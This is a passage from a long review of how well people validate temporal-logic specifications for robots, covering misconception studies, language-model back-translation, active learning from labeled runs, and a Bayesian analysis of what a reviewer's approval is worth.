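Another group of errors resembles the early stopping that Siu and colleagues suspected in 2023. The formula

$$G(\text{Red} \rightarrow (X\,\text{not Red} \;\text{and}\; X\,X\,\text{Red}))$$

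makes Red blink forever once it has come on. Eight people said simply that Red blinks forever, and overlooked that Red might never come on. Greenman and colleagues see a kind of confirmation bias here, and think that asking people for one run that satisfies the formula and one that does not might have prevented the error.

They also found that English words can mislead as easily as symbols. In the second round, students used a notation that spells X as "after", and some wrote "Red after not Red", as they would in English. The software accepted this because it silently put an "and" between the terms. The board that maintains the Alloy language agreed to make such formulas produce an error message. The 2024 STL experiment also used words for its operators, though "always" and "eventually" are much closer to their everyday meanings.

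### Finite runs and later work

LTL describes infinite runs, but robot runs are finite. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic (LTL)*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues (2024) tested people on LTLf, a variant of LTL for finite runs. They drew on more than 3,000 responses collected over three years. They gave the LTLf questions to two classes of 22 and 18 students and to 24 people attending a research symposium, all of whom already knew LTL.

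Knowing LTL can itself mislead people here. In LTL, "not X Red" and "X not Red" mean the same thing, because there is always a next state. In LTLf, the last state has no next state, so there "X Red" and "X not Red" are both false and "not X Red" is true. People also lost track of how long a run could be. The formula

$$G\,\text{Red} \;\text{and}\; X_w\,X_w\,\text{not Red},$$

where $X_w$ means "in the next state, if there is one", looks contradictory. A run of one or two states satisfies it, and no longer run can. Greenman and colleagues counted 17 and seven errors of this type in the two classes and eight at the symposium. The symposium attendees also made the "exactly one state" error eight times, so that misconception has now turned up in two separate groups of specialists. The counts do not say how many answers each group gave to the relevant questions, so they can't be turned into rates.

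STL avoids some of these problems because its operators have explicit time limits. But a run can end before an interval does, and someone then has to decide how to interpret the formula. That is why the constructed example needed a rule for robots that arrive early.

Greenman and colleagues now offer a free online LTL Tutor, and their test questions are public. Practicing with these could well remove the misconceptions about individual operators. But none of their three kinds of question trains people to search for losing runs.

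Some researchers have tried restricted English instead of formulas. In *An Empirical Study of the Intuitive Understanding of a Formal Pattern Language*, Henkel, Hauff and colleagues tested sentence templates with exact formal meanings. Readers understood the commonly used templates well, but in several critical edge cases even those who had met formal logic before did not reliably read the sentences as the designers intended.

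### Reanalyzing the LTL data for affirmation bias

Siu and colleagues reanalyzed the trace-checking answers from rounds two to four of the LTL study to see whether trained people showed the same affirmation bias as Siu's participants. They treated a run that satisfied the formula (a match) like a valid specification, and a run that broke it (a mismatch) like an invalid one.

Accuracy was higher than in the STL experiment. Siu and colleagues attribute this partly to participants choosing between two answers instead of three, and partly to all of them knowing some LTL. Participants gave significantly more right answers than wrong ones in every case except the mismatching runs in what appears to be the talk-aloud round. Mismatches also looked harder than matches in the second round, where the spreads of right and wrong answers overlapped.

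If the pattern is real, it helps separate the two explanations for the 2023 errors, which are that participants leaned toward "valid" or that they stopped at the first winning plan. Trace checking involves only one run, so stopping early can't cause errors there, and difficulty with mismatches would point to a leaning toward "yes".

The misconceptions offer a simpler explanation. Someone who thinks that "Red until Blue" allows Blue never to come on will accept a run that breaks the formula, and so will someone who reads plain "Red" as "eventually Red". These two mistakes account for 41 of the 64 classified errors in the second round and 11 of the 14 in the fourth. People who made them answered "yes" because they misunderstood the formula, and might have answered "no" just as readily to a formula they understood. There were only nine trace questions, so one or two hard ones that happened to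 be mismatches could produce the whole difference. A proper test would pair each formula with both a matching and a mismatching run.

The data provide even less evidence about specialists. The 29 researchers made only four classified errors in 116 answers, too few for any analysis to find a reliable bias. The lack of a significant result in the talk-aloud round is also weak evidence, because it comes from only 11 people. The reanalysis is therefore consistent with affirmation bias among trained users but adds little evidence for it.

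Studies of the specification language Z found similar results. Siu and colleagues report that Vinter and co-workers found that computer scientists trained in Z often fell back on everyday reasoning, especially when a specification mentioned real-world things, and showed a similar bias toward approval. Years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training. When Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer tested students in a specification course, the students were right 89% of the time on the meaning of symbols, 79% on logical implications and 63% on incomplete operations.

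### Confidence

None of these studies reports whether trained users know when they are wrong. Greenman and colleagues asked students in their second round how confident they were but did not publish the results. They did not ask the researchers to rate their own expertise, because asking at the start could have lowered the researchers' confidence and asking at the end might only have recorded how well they thought they had done. Dokhanchi and colleagues report no confidence ratings from their survey, and Siu and colleagues mention none from the Z studies. The LTL data are public, so if they include the second-round ratings, anyone could compare students' confidence on right and wrong answers. The two STL experiments remain the main evidence on whether specialists know when they are wrong.

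## Checking specifications through restatements and examples

Trained people misread even formulas with only a few operators, and reviewers in both STL experiments overlooked losing runs. Some researchers have responded by having reviewers judge something other than a formula. One approach translates the formula back into English, and the reviewer judges whether the sentence matches the intended meaning. In another, the reviewer sees individual runs and judges whether each one is acceptable. Both judgments are easier than deciding whether every run that a formula allows is acceptable, but they leave more unchecked.

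### Putting a formula back into English

Ye and Yin built a program whose users read and write only English. A language model turns the user's request into an STL formula, and a second step translates the formula back into English. The user then accepts the restatement or says what is wrong with it. If the user corrects it, the model writes a new formula, and the cycle repeats for up to ten rounds. If the user still hasn't accepted, the program returns no formula.

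In the projector-blind case, the model first wrote F instead of G. Its restatement read "the blind is closed at some point within the next 300 seconds". The user replied that the blind had to stay closed throughout the five minutes, the model changed the operator, and the user accepted the new restatement. Anyone who speaks English can tell "at some point" from "throughout" without knowing what F and G mean.

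Ye and Yin argue that translating a request into a formula is harder than translating a formula back into words, because it often requires guessing at details the request leaves out. Translating back only requires reading off the thresholds, time limits and connections already in the formula. The LTL study found a similar difference in people, who made about half as many errors when reading formulas as when writing them.

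The model that writes the restatement is given the formula but not the user's request. This matters because a model given both might restate the request instead of the formula, and the user would then be likely to accept even a wrong formula.

ClarifySTL, as Ye and Yin describe it, asks users about ambiguities before translating, so it can't detect when a clear request is translated into the wrong formula. NL2Spec shows which part of the request each part of the formula came from and lets users correct the parts, but Ye and Yin object that this requires users to reason about logical structure.

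### What the tests measured

Ye and Yin tested the program on 500 requests about driver assistance, drones, smart homes and automated guided vehicles. Domain experts wrote the requests, and in 43 of them they deliberately left out something that a formula needs, such as a time limit. Ye and Yin tried seven Qwen language models as the translator.

| Translator | First formula correct | Accepted by simulated user | Corrections per request | Accepted by real users |
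|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6.8% | 7.8% | 8.34 | 3 of 40 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.6% | 48.0% | 5.34 | 20 of 40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.2% | 76.0% | 2.83 | 25 of 40 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 86.4% | 98.0% | 0.41 | 40 of 40 |
| Qwen3.6-Flash | 81.4% | 99.0% | 0.32 | 38 of 40 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 89.0% | 99.2% | 0.20 | 37 of 40 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 88.6% | 99.2% | 0.19 | 39 of 40 |

The two strongest translators got about 89% of requests right on the first attempt, and the loop raised the accuracy of the top four to between 98.0% and 99.2%. The smallest model hardly improved because it rarely acted on corrections. When asked to keep a fan running for 240 seconds, it produced a formula that kept the fan on forever and repeated it until the ten rounds ran out.

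The first percentage in each row is the share of formulas that matched the request. The second, which Ye and Yin call closed-loop accuracy, is the share that the user accepted within ten rounds, whether or not the formula was right. Three language models simulated the user in these tests by comparing the request with the restatement and voting, and after a rejection the program wrote the user's correction. For the 43 incomplete requests, the simulated user was given a completed version written by an expert, so it always had an exact statement of the intended request.

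Experts later checked 634 of the formulas that the models had accepted and judged 629 correct (99.2%). If that rate applies to the strongest translators, about 98.4% of their requests ended in a correct formula (0.992 × 0.992), so most of the improvement is real. But the experts judged the formulas by reading them, and the researchers in the LTL study misread about one short formula in seven.

The reported 99.5% agreement with experts is also for the three-model panel, which made the same accept-or-reject decision as experts on 398 of 400 cases they had already labeled. It accepted one of the 151 formulas that didn't match the request and rejected one of the 249 that did. Two models that compared requests directly with formulas agreed with experts 92.8% and 94.4% of the time, but each worked alone and on a different set of 500 cases. Some of the panel's advantage may therefore come from voting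 or from easier cases.

A better-controlled test compared useful corrections with a message saying only that the formula was wrong and the model should try again. The strongest model reached 99.5% with useful corrections. With the bare message it reached 89.9%, hardly better than its first attempts in the main test. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 76.0% with useful corrections and 50.0% with the bare message. Most of the gain therefore came from the content of the corrections, so a reviewer who only rejects a formula adds little.

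### Careless and real users

The simulated user compared every restatement closely, which people may not do. Ye and Yin imitated a less careful user by making the program accept 10% of the formulas it should have rejected. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the acceptance rate rose to 92.0% while true accuracy fell from 76.0% to 62.5%, so about a third of the accepted formulas were wrong. The strongest model lost only about two points of accuracy, because it rarely produced a wrong formula.

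Nobody knows whether 10% is realistic for people. Participants in the 2023 STL experiment approved most of the specifications that could lose, though they faced a harder question. If a translator is wrong on 11% of first attempts and users overlook half of the wrong restatements, at least 5.5% of requests would end with a wrong formula. At worst, a user who accepts everything gets the accuracy of the first attempt. Most of the method's safety therefore comes from the translator, and the user's role is to catch the remaining errors.

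Ye and Yin also ran 280 sessions with real people, who supplied 40 requests and tried each one with all seven translators. Participants reached a formula they were willing to accept in 202 sessions (72%), including 154 of the 160 sessions that used the four strongest models.

The paper doesn't show how often participants were right, because it reports no check of the formulas they accepted. The 634 audited formulas all came from the automated judge, so the rate at which people accept wrong formulas, which matters most for sign-off, is unknown. The paper also doesn't give the number of participants or their background. Participants saw the same 40 requests with seven translators, so in later sessions they may already have known what to look for.

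### Wrong formulas that passed

Ye and Yin's paper shows twelve sessions step by step. Six end in acceptance, but two of those six seem to produce the wrong formula, at least as printed.

In one, the request was that the hazard lights start flashing within half a second whenever the driver presses the switch or the car places an emergency call. The accepted formula is

$$(\text{switch} \rightarrow F_{[0,\,0.5]}\,\text{flash}) \;\text{ and }\; (\text{call} \rightarrow F_{[0,\,0.5]}\,\text{flash}).$$

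The formula has no "always" in front, so it covers only a switch pressed or a call placed at time 0. Leaving out "always" was the most common error people made when writing LTL formulas. The six earlier attempts did begin with "always", but the model dropped it while fixing something else. According to the paper, the restatement was that both rules must hold, which sounds right to anyone who assumes rules apply all the time.

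The other request was for a drone to reach its cruising altitude band within 40 seconds and then stay there for five minutes. The model's first formula was equivalent to $F_{[0,\,40]}\,G_{[0,\,300]}\,(78 \le \text{altitude} \le 82)$, a reasonable encoding, but the simulated user rejected it. Seven rounds later, the simulated user accepted a formula of the form "outside the band, until inside the band and staying there". Ye and Yin define "until" so that the first condition must still hold when the second becomes true. The drone would have to be outside and inside the band at the same instant, so no flight can satisfy the formula. Dokhanchi and colleagues' check for unsatisfiable formulas would catch this mistake.

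Ye and Yin chose these sessions to illustrate how repairs work, so they aren't a random sample, and the printed formulas may be abridged. Two errors in six therefore don't contradict the audit. They do show how a wrong formula goes unnoticed, either because the sentence is vaguer than the formula where the mistake lies or because the reader fills in what the sentence leaves out.

The restatement can also be wrong. One request concerned times when solar generation is greater than household demand. The model immediately wrote a correct formula, but the restatement said "not equal to" instead of "greater than", and the session ran through all ten rounds without agreement. That error only wasted time. A user who never sees the formula would not be able to detect the opposite error, where the restatement sounds right but the formula is wrong. Ye and Yin acknowledge that a user's acceptance isn't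 a proof and depends on a faithful restatement.

### Why English helped in 2026 but not in 2023

In 2023, Siu and colleagues found no detectable benefit from replacing STL symbols with English words. This need not contradict the results of Ye and Yin, because the two studies asked readers different questions. Siu's participants had to decide whether every run that met the specification would win a game. That requires a search through possible behavior, which readers still have to do when the wording is plain. In Ye and Yin's 2026 study, the user had to decide whether a sentence meant the same thing as a request, which is mostly a comparison of two texts.

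Formula A from the grid example shows the difference. In English, it requires the robot to be at (5,5) at some point in the first 30 steps, and to stay in the two left-hand columns or above row 4 throughout the first 20 steps. That wording gives no hint of the late run under the guard.

Suppose a person had asked for the robot to reach the goal within 30 steps without being tagged. The restatement doesn't mention the guard, and it sets a limit of 20 steps that the person never gave, so they can reject it without imagining any runs. They would probably reject formula B too, because it forbids the safe route along the bottom row that their request allows. Formula B is valid in the experiments' sense, so agreement with a request is a stricter test than validity in this respect.

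Comparing a restatement with the request works only if the request is sound. If a person had asked for exactly what formula A says, believing that 20 steps were enough, the restatement would repeat their mistake and they would accept it. Specifications that an algorithm infers from recorded behavior have no request, so a reviewer can judge only the formula's consequences and faces the 2023 question again.

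The 2023 result comes from scoring people against known answers, while the high figures from 2026 come mainly from language models comparing texts. The 2026 paper therefore doesn't establish that people catch errors in restatements. Some readers misunderstood some of Henkel and colleagues' sentence templates, which is a reason to expect that people will sometimes miss errors.

### Labeling runs that separate rival formulas

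Siu and colleagues recommended showing example runs beside a specification. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, describe a program that finds the formula from a person's verdicts on runs, without showing them the specification. The program chooses which runs to ask about, which is what "active learning" means in machine learning. The formulas are written in LTLf, not STL, so they contain no deadlines or numerical thresholds.

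The program starts with a few labeled runs and lists every formula up to a certain size that agrees with them. It takes the smallest as its current guess, picks a rival from the list and looks for a run that one of the two allows and the other forbids. The person says whether that run is acceptable. Either answer eliminates one of the two formulas, along with every other formula on the list that disagrees with the answer. If no run separates the two, they are equivalent and the program discards the rival without asking. It stops when no rivals remain.

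In Roy and Huang's example, a robot must deliver each object before it picks up another. At one stage, the program's candidate formula required only that a delivery come at some point after every pickup, which also allows two pickups in a row. The program showed the user a run with two pickups followed by a delivery. The user rejected it, and the program switched to the correct formula. A person making up their own examples might never have thought of that run.

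Roy and Huang tested the program on 36 target formulas. When it compared its guess with every alternative, it found a formula equivalent to the target each time. This took an average of 16.2 labeled runs when any sequence of events was possible, including ten chosen at random at the start, and 12.5 when the runs had to be feasible in a simulated environment.

The "teacher" that labeled runs in these tests was software that held the target formula and never made a mistake. Roy and Huang leave human users and mistaken labels to future work. One wrong label permanently removes the correct formula from the list. If a person mislabeled one run in 100, independently each time, about 15% of 16-label sessions would lose the correct formula. At one in 20, more than half would. People may well be better at saying whether they like a run than at checking it against a formula, but the program picks runs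 on which plausible formulas disagree, and those are likely to include cases that people find hard to judge.

The method also depends on the right formula being on the list. When a program is choosing between formulas A and B, any run that separates them satisfies A and leaves the safe area after step 20. If the program shows the late run that passes under the guard, the person rejects it, which eliminates A. But the program might instead show a run that stays in row 1 until it reaches the right-hand column and then goes straight up. That run reaches the goal at step 28 without being tagged, so the person accepts it, which eliminates B. The program could then expose the flaw in A only by comparing it with a third formula, such as one that bans just the nine dangerous squares. If the list lacks such a formula, the program may settle on A.

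Formula size is a practical obstacle. The largest targets had seven parts, counting each operator and each basic condition. Formula A has nine even before counting its time limits and thresholds, which would multiply the number of candidates. For seven-part targets, raising the size limit on the list by one step increased the running time from about 8 seconds to 70 and required 3.4 gigabytes of memory. According to Roy and Huang, an earlier program by Linard and Tůmová learns STL formulas from labeled signals, but it also needs the teacher to judge how close each guess is to the target. A person with only an intent in mind can't make that judgment.

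A quicker version of the program, which compared its guess with only three rivals per round, ended with a wrong formula in 135 of 320 sessions in the simulated environments. When Roy and Huang tested the final guesses on random runs, 60 runs exposed three of the 135 wrong formulas, and 300 exposed 21. The formulas that went undetected disagreed with the target on at most about one random run in 500. A reviewer who watches a few dozen ordinary runs and sees nothing wrong has therefore learned very little about rare cases.

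### Explanations and timelines

Words convey the structure of a formula over time poorly, and pictures might help. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, discuss ltl2timeline, a tool that draws an LTL formula as a timeline so that people can inspect it without specialist training. They also asked six language models to translate 15 requirements into LTL and to explain which phrase of the requirement each part of the formula covers.

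Their two research questions concern how often the models translate correctly and how consistently they give the same answer, not whether a reader with an explanation or a timeline would notice a wrong formula. The explanations have a weakness that Ye and Yin's restatements avoid, because the model writes the formula and the explanation together, with the requirement in its input. The explanation can therefore match the requirement even if the model misinterprets the requirement or writes a formula that doesn't match its interpretation.

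A timeline looks more promising for catching a flaw like the one in formula A. If it included the time limits, it would show the safety rule as a bar ending at step 20 and the time for arrival as a bar continuing to step 30, so the ten uncovered steps would be hard to miss. LTL has no numeric time limits, so the drawing would need an STL version. The reviewer would also still have to work out whether the robot could do any harm during the gap. A graphical format may not help, since the decision trees in the 2023 experiment did no better than the raw formulas.

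### Generating edge cases

Hurley and colleagues suggested in 2024, but did not test, that software could look for awkward cases for the reviewer. It would generate a varied set of trajectories that satisfy the specification with the lowest possible robustness, meaning that they only just comply, and the reviewer would judge whether each one is acceptable. This suits cases where nobody can write down the reviewer's intent, because the software needs only the formula and the robot's movement rules.

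Showing reviewers the trajectories with the lowest robustness would work well when a threshold is too loose. For example, if the guard can tag the robot from one square away but the specification only requires the robot to stay more than half a square away, those trajectories would pass right beside the guard and the reviewer would see the robot lose.

The proposal fails on formula A if the software applies it literally. The predicate "x = 5" has robustness $-|x - 5|$, which is 0 at best. The robustness of the whole formula is the smaller of its two clauses' values, so every satisfying run scores exactly 0 and the software cannot rank them. Replacing "at the goal" with "within half a square of the goal" does not break the tie. Every satisfying run then scores 0.5, because the safety clause never scores below 1 on a run that satisfies it.

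The safety clause alone does distinguish between runs, but in the wrong direction:

| Run | Robustness of the safety clause | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Up the left edge and along the top, arriving at step 10 | 1 | Wins |
| Shuttles between (0,0) and (1,0)'s neighbor (0,1) until step 20, then passes under the guard and arrives at step 30 | 2 | Loses |

The losing run scores higher because it stays on the left edge, two squares from the boundary, for as long as the clause applies. After that, the clause no longer constrains it. A search for low robustness would show the reviewer the winning run first.

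The flaw in formula A is in its timing, so the software should look for runs with little slack in time. The ten-step route would still satisfy the formula if it were shifted 20 steps later. The original losing run leaves the safe area at step 21, one step after the rule ends, and would break the rule if it left one step earlier. Searching for the least slack would therefore produce runs that leave the safe area at step 21 or reach the goal at step 30.

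The robot loses in many of these runs. For example, if it steps from (1,1) to (2,1) at step 21 and then heads for the goal by a shortest route, 34 of the 35 possible routes go through the guard's reach. A reviewer who saw any two of the 35 would see the robot tagged at least once. The robot does not lose on any of the ten-step routes.

Generated edge cases would also reveal the flaw in formula C, because the software would find no run that satisfies it. They would not reveal that formula B is stricter than necessary, because the software would show only runs that satisfy the formula, and the safe route along the bottom row does not. To catch that, the software would also have to show runs that narrowly break the rules and ask the reviewer whether any should have been allowed. Some flaws, such as a missing rule about a second guard, lie far from any threshold or deadline, and a search near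 the formula's limits would find them only by luck. The reviewer must also recognize a bad run, which is easy when a guard tags the robot but much harder when the intent is to "watch out for nearby cyclists".

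## What a human approval of a specification is worth

How far a manager should trust an approved specification depends on the reviewer's accuracy, how likely the specification was to be valid before review, and how often the reviewer approves invalid ones. Siu and colleagues warn that a statistically detectable ability to judge specifications is necessary for useful validation but not sufficient.

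### One approval

The odds that a specification is valid are the probability that it is valid divided by the probability that it is not. By Bayes' rule, an approval multiplies these odds by a likelihood ratio:

$$\text{odds after approval} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{approve} \mid \text{valid})}{P(\text{approve} \mid \text{invalid})}.$$

Suppose a reviewer is right 65% of the time, the 2024 average, on valid and invalid specifications alike. This reviewer approves 65% of the valid ones and 35% of the invalid ones, so an approval multiplies the odds that a specification is valid by about 1.86. That raises a 50% chance of validity to 65%, and an 80% chance to 88%.

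The evidence only roughly supports the assumption that people are equally accurate on valid and invalid specifications. Hurley and colleagues found no significant effect of validity, but their experiment could have missed a gap of 13 percentage points. A gap of that size in either direction would put the first result between 63% and 67%, so the assumption has little effect on that result.

Suppose engineers submit 1,000 specifications, of which 800 are valid. A reviewer approves 520 valid and 70 invalid ones, so 12% of the approved specifications are invalid, compared with 20% of those submitted. The reviewer rejects the other 410, of which 280 are valid. Engineers who notice that most rejections are false alarms may start to override them.

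Whether the review should change the manager's decision depends on how much worse it is to use a bad specification than to reject a good one. The manager should use a specification if the odds that it is valid exceed the loss from using a bad one divided by the loss from rejecting a good one. If the specification had an 80% chance of being valid before the review, the odds are 7.4 to 1 after an approval and 2.2 to 1 after a rejection. If using a bad specification is more than 7.4 times as harmful as rejecting a good one, the manager should not rely on it even after an approval. If it is less than 2.2 times as harmful, the manager should use it even after a rejection. For a robot that could injure someone, the ratio is surely above 7.4.

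Approvals in the 2023 experiment may have been worth even less. Half of the specifications were valid and the average accuracy was 45%, so the share of valid specifications that participants approved and the share of invalid ones that they rejected for the right reason must add up to about 90%. If participants never rejected an invalid specification for the wrong reason, they approved invalid specifications about 10 percentage points more often than valid ones. An approval was therefore evidence that a specification was valid only if participants rejected more than about a tenth of the invalid ones for the wrong reason. They probably did, since they had to choose between two kinds of "invalid", but the reported averages aren't enough to confirm it.

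### How a leaning toward approval weakens it

Reviewers with the same overall accuracy can give approvals of very different value. All three of these hypothetical reviewers are right 65% of the time when half of the specifications are valid:

| Reviewer | Approves valid | Approves invalid | Approval raises 50% to | Approval raises 80% to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 85% | 55% | 61% | 86% |
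| Even-handed | 65% | 35% | 65% | 88% |
| Skeptical | 45% | 15% | 75% | 92% |

The lenient reviewer's approval is the weakest evidence that a specification is correct, because that reviewer approves most readily. The same reviewer's rejection is the strongest evidence against it. It lowers a 50% chance that the specification is correct to 25%, while the skeptical reviewer's rejection lowers it only to 39%. A manager whose reviewers tend to approve should therefore take their rare objections seriously.

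Kaufman, Murali and two co-authors (2026) measured both approval rates for a related task in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. They asked 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers, to judge assertions written by language models. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition fails, and these described what a function's output should look like. The participants correctly identified 73.9% of the correct assertions and 49.0% of the incorrect ones.

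They therefore approved 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.45. An approval raises a 50% chance that an assertion is correct to 59%, and an 80% chance to 85%. The researchers had expected to study the effect of explanatory comments and noticed the gap only during the analysis, so they had not planned to test for it. But the gap is large, and participants answered only "correct" or "incorrect", as in the 2024 STL experiment.

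Kaufman and Murali counted an assertion as incorrect if it was too strict, meaning that it rejected some correct output. For robots, specifications that are too permissive matter more, and the losing specifications in the STL experiments were of this kind. The closest evidence on permissiveness is the programmers' ratings of how completely each correct assertion described its function, which had a correlation of only 0.18 with an independent measure of how many bugs the assertion would catch.

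### Several approvals

If two reviewers are each right 65% of the time and judge independently, approval from both raises the chance that a specification is valid from 50% to about 78%. Reaching 99% takes eight such approvals. But a valid specification has only about a 3% chance (0.65⁸) of receiving all eight, so requiring them would reject almost every valid specification.

A better rule is to stop when approvals outnumber rejections by eight, or the reverse. It reaches the right verdict about 99% of the time but takes an average of 26 reviewers per specification. With programmers like those in Kaufman and Murali's study, 99% confidence that an assertion is correct would require 13 approvals and no rejections, which a correct assertion would receive about 2% of the time.

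These figures assume that reviewers err independently, so that once we know whether a specification is valid, one reviewer's answer gives no information about another's. This assumption fails when reviewers share a misconception. For example, several of the specialists tested on linear temporal logic read "eventually" as if it meant the first time something happens.

A simple model shows how much less useful extra approvals are when reviewers tend to miss the same flaws. Suppose half of the invalid specifications have an obvious flaw, and each reviewer approves only 10% of them. The other half have a subtle flaw, and each reviewer approves 60%. On average, reviewers still approve 35% of invalid specifications. They approve 65% of valid ones, which are all equally easy to judge. If a specification starts with a 50% chance of being valid, two approvals raise that to 70%, and eight raise it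 to only 79%. If all invalid specifications were equally hard to judge, the figures would be 78% and 99%. The extra reviewers add little because most of the invalid specifications that pass the first few reviews have subtle flaws, which most reviewers miss.

The programmers' results suggest that real errors can be this uneven. One function returns the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. The incorrect assertion for it kept duplicates from the first list, so it rejected some correct outputs. Only 10% of participants noticed the error, while 92% accepted the correct version. Approval of such an assertion has a likelihood ratio of about 1.03, so ten approvals would raise a 50% chance that it is correct to 56%.

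For another function, participants rejected both the correct and the incorrect assertion 82% of the time. They were responding to something about the function unrelated to whether the assertion was right. Kaufman and Murali chose these functions for their extreme results, and each version received only about 14 answers on average, so the true differences are probably smaller.

People and tools that check a specification in different ways are more likely to make independent errors. An organization would probably learn more from having one person read the formula, another judge simulated runs and a program check for contradictions than from having three people read the formula.

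### Siding with the most confident reviewer

When two reviewers disagree, a manager might side with the one who sounds more confident. This helps only if confidence reliably distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer from the same reviewer, picking the one with the higher confidence rating would find the right answer only about 53% of the time, by a rough estimate from the 2023 data.

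Comparing two people's confidence ratings is probably even harder, because in 2023 the ratings varied far more between people than between one person's right and wrong answers. Choosing the more confident reviewer would help if generally confident people were also more accurate. The 2024 data showed a weak tendency in that direction, but it was not significant.

The programmers' average confidence was between 3.98 and 4.14 on a scale from 0 to 5, regardless of whether the assertion was correct or whether they judged it correctly. Their experience, Python skill and practice in writing assertions did not predict accuracy either. Comments that left out part of what an assertion required raised average confidence from 3.99 to 4.25, although participants judged only 54% of those assertions correctly, compared with 63% when there was no comment. A manager who chose reviewers by confidence might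 therefore favor those who had read incomplete comments.

### Whether the experiments apply to real approvals

These calculations all use accuracy figures from short experiments with games and small functions. Several objections to applying those figures to real robots are worth answering.

The 2024 team accept that a program could decide the question, and reply that they needed an objective answer for scoring, which is true. They also predict that people will do worse with vaguer intents, but they have no data on this. They could be wrong, since most adults can recognize a car passing too close to a cyclist without being able to define "too close".

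Given this objection, engineers should let a program check any acceptance criteria they can write down exactly, and have people review the rest. The 65% figure does not directly measure how accurate people are on that remaining part, and nobody has measured it.

**Real reviewers know the domain, and have tools, colleagues and time.** Data bear on several parts of this objection:

- *Domain knowledge.* The 2024 team agree that people familiar with the task would be more useful participants than formal methods experts. Neither STL experiment included any. The programmers were working in a familiar language with the function's code and description in front of them, and they still accepted about half of the incorrect assertions. Familiarity can also mislead, since computer scientists trained in the specification language Z tended to reason informally when a specification mentioned real-world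 things.
- *Time.* Drawing trajectories doubled the time people spent in 2024 without detectably improving accuracy. The programmers who caught an incorrect assertion spent 123 seconds on it on average, compared with 97 seconds for those who accepted it. This could mean that care helps, or only that people who suspect an error spend time confirming it.
- *Tools.* Software that checked each trajectory against the formula didn't detectably help in 2024 either. Nobody in either experiment could use a model checker, which can search all of the allowed runs.
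- *Colleagues.* No participant could discuss a case with anyone. Discussion might expose misconceptions, or it might spread them.

If real specifications are longer than the ones tested, the reviewer's job is harder. Neither length nor nesting significantly predicted errors in specifications of 17 to 97 symbols, and code complexity did not explain why programmers did worse on incorrect assertions, but these results are evidence only about short specifications. Splitting a long specification into small rules and approving each one would not solve the problem, because a flaw can lie in how the rules fit together. In formula A from the grid example, each clause is reasonable, but the safety clause leaves ten steps uncovered, which creates the danger.

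**Real mistakes have worse consequences.** Neither experiment tested higher stakes. Fear of losses could make a lenient reviewer skeptical without making them better at telling valid specifications from invalid ones. Based on the table of hypothetical reviewers, an approval would then raise the chance that a specification is valid from 50% to 75% instead of 61%, but the reviewer would reject more than half of the valid specifications. An engineer under a deadline may also feel pressure to approve, because the harm from a delay is obvious and an undetected flaw does no harm until something goes wrong.

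Real reviewers also have expectations about how often specifications are sound. Siu and colleagues think a memorable example is likely to influence a reviewer more than the true rate. A reviewer who remembers one bad accident may reject too much, and one who has approved fifty specifications without trouble may barely read the next. If a high rate of sound specifications influences reviewers' verdicts, a manager who starts from an 80% chance that a specification is sound and then adjusts it for the approval counts that rate twice.

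### What standards and proposals ask of reviewers

Engineers who build safety-critical systems rely on people to confirm that requirements are right. IEEE 1012, a standard for verification and validation, defines validation as determining whether a product "solves the right problems" and meets its intended use and its users' needs. A program can't determine this alone because its input doesn't include the users' needs.

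Aviation has more specific rules in DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, and DO-333, its formal methods supplement, which adapts the standard's objectives for reviewing requirements, designs and code. According to *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C*, a 2011 slide deck, engineers may replace some testing with formal analysis as certification evidence, but some testing is always necessary. A formal model must also be a "conservative representation", meaning that anything engineers prove about the model must also be true of what it represents.

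For a formula that stands for an English requirement, this comes close to the question that the STL reviewers faced. The requirement must allow every behavior that the formula allows. If the requirement exists only in English, someone has to judge this by reading, and a proof about the formula can't replace that judgment. The rule on testing matters too, because approval in aviation is one check among several, and tests can expose a bad requirement that everyone has approved.

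It is hard to tell from experience how well this works with formal requirements. In 2012, NASA's Langley Research Center commissioned Boeing and Rockwell Collins to produce guidance on using formal methods in certification, because it expected that the DO-333 supplement would not be enough. NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies* presents the result, which illustrates three kinds of formal methods by applying them to the same flight guidance system. Moy (2017) reports in *Formal program verification in avionics certification* that five years after DO-333 was adopted, no certification project had acknowledged using it, and blames a lack of consensus on how to apply it.

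Safety engineer Nancy Leveson gives a reason to care more about the approval of requirements than about proofs that software meets them. In her Communications of the ACM column *Are You Sure Your Software Will Not Kill Anyone?* (2020), she writes that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". She has examined hundreds of accidents over 40 years and says that none involved software that wrongly implemented correct, complete and safe requirements. One of her examples is the inertial reference software of the Ariane 4 rocket, which was safe there but led to an explosion when engineers reused it in the Ariane 5.

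She relies on her own experience rather than a published count, and her categories favor her conclusion. She reports that when others blame a flaw in the software's logic, she always finds that it came from inadequate requirements. But almost any flaw could be classified this way, because a sufficiently complete requirement would rule it out. Testing also removes many coding errors before a system enters service, so requirements errors would cause a large share of accidents even if coding errors were more common at first. Another article in the same magazine makes the more cautious claim that software was operating exactly as specified in "many, if not most" software-related accidents.

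Even the cautious version means that measured human accuracy is poor at the step that most needs checking. Leveson's argument also implies that approving a formula is not enough. She treats safety as a property of the whole system, including its operators and surroundings, and argues that formal verification can show only that two formal models agree. For example, a reviewer who sees only a formula and a map can't tell that the map leaves out a second guard.

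Some recent proposals for AI-written software would rely more on human approvals. Endres and co-workers suggest that developers review short assertions instead of all the code a language model writes. Lahiri imagines language models helping people turn their intent into tests, assertions and formal specifications, which would then be used to check the code. People would have less to read, and a machine could enforce what they approve. But each approval would matter more, because no one would be reading the code to catch problems that a wrong assertion misses. Both proposals assume that developers can judge such assertions, and Kaufman and Murali's results, from a study Endres co-wrote, cast doubt on that.

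### Human ratings as evidence of correctness

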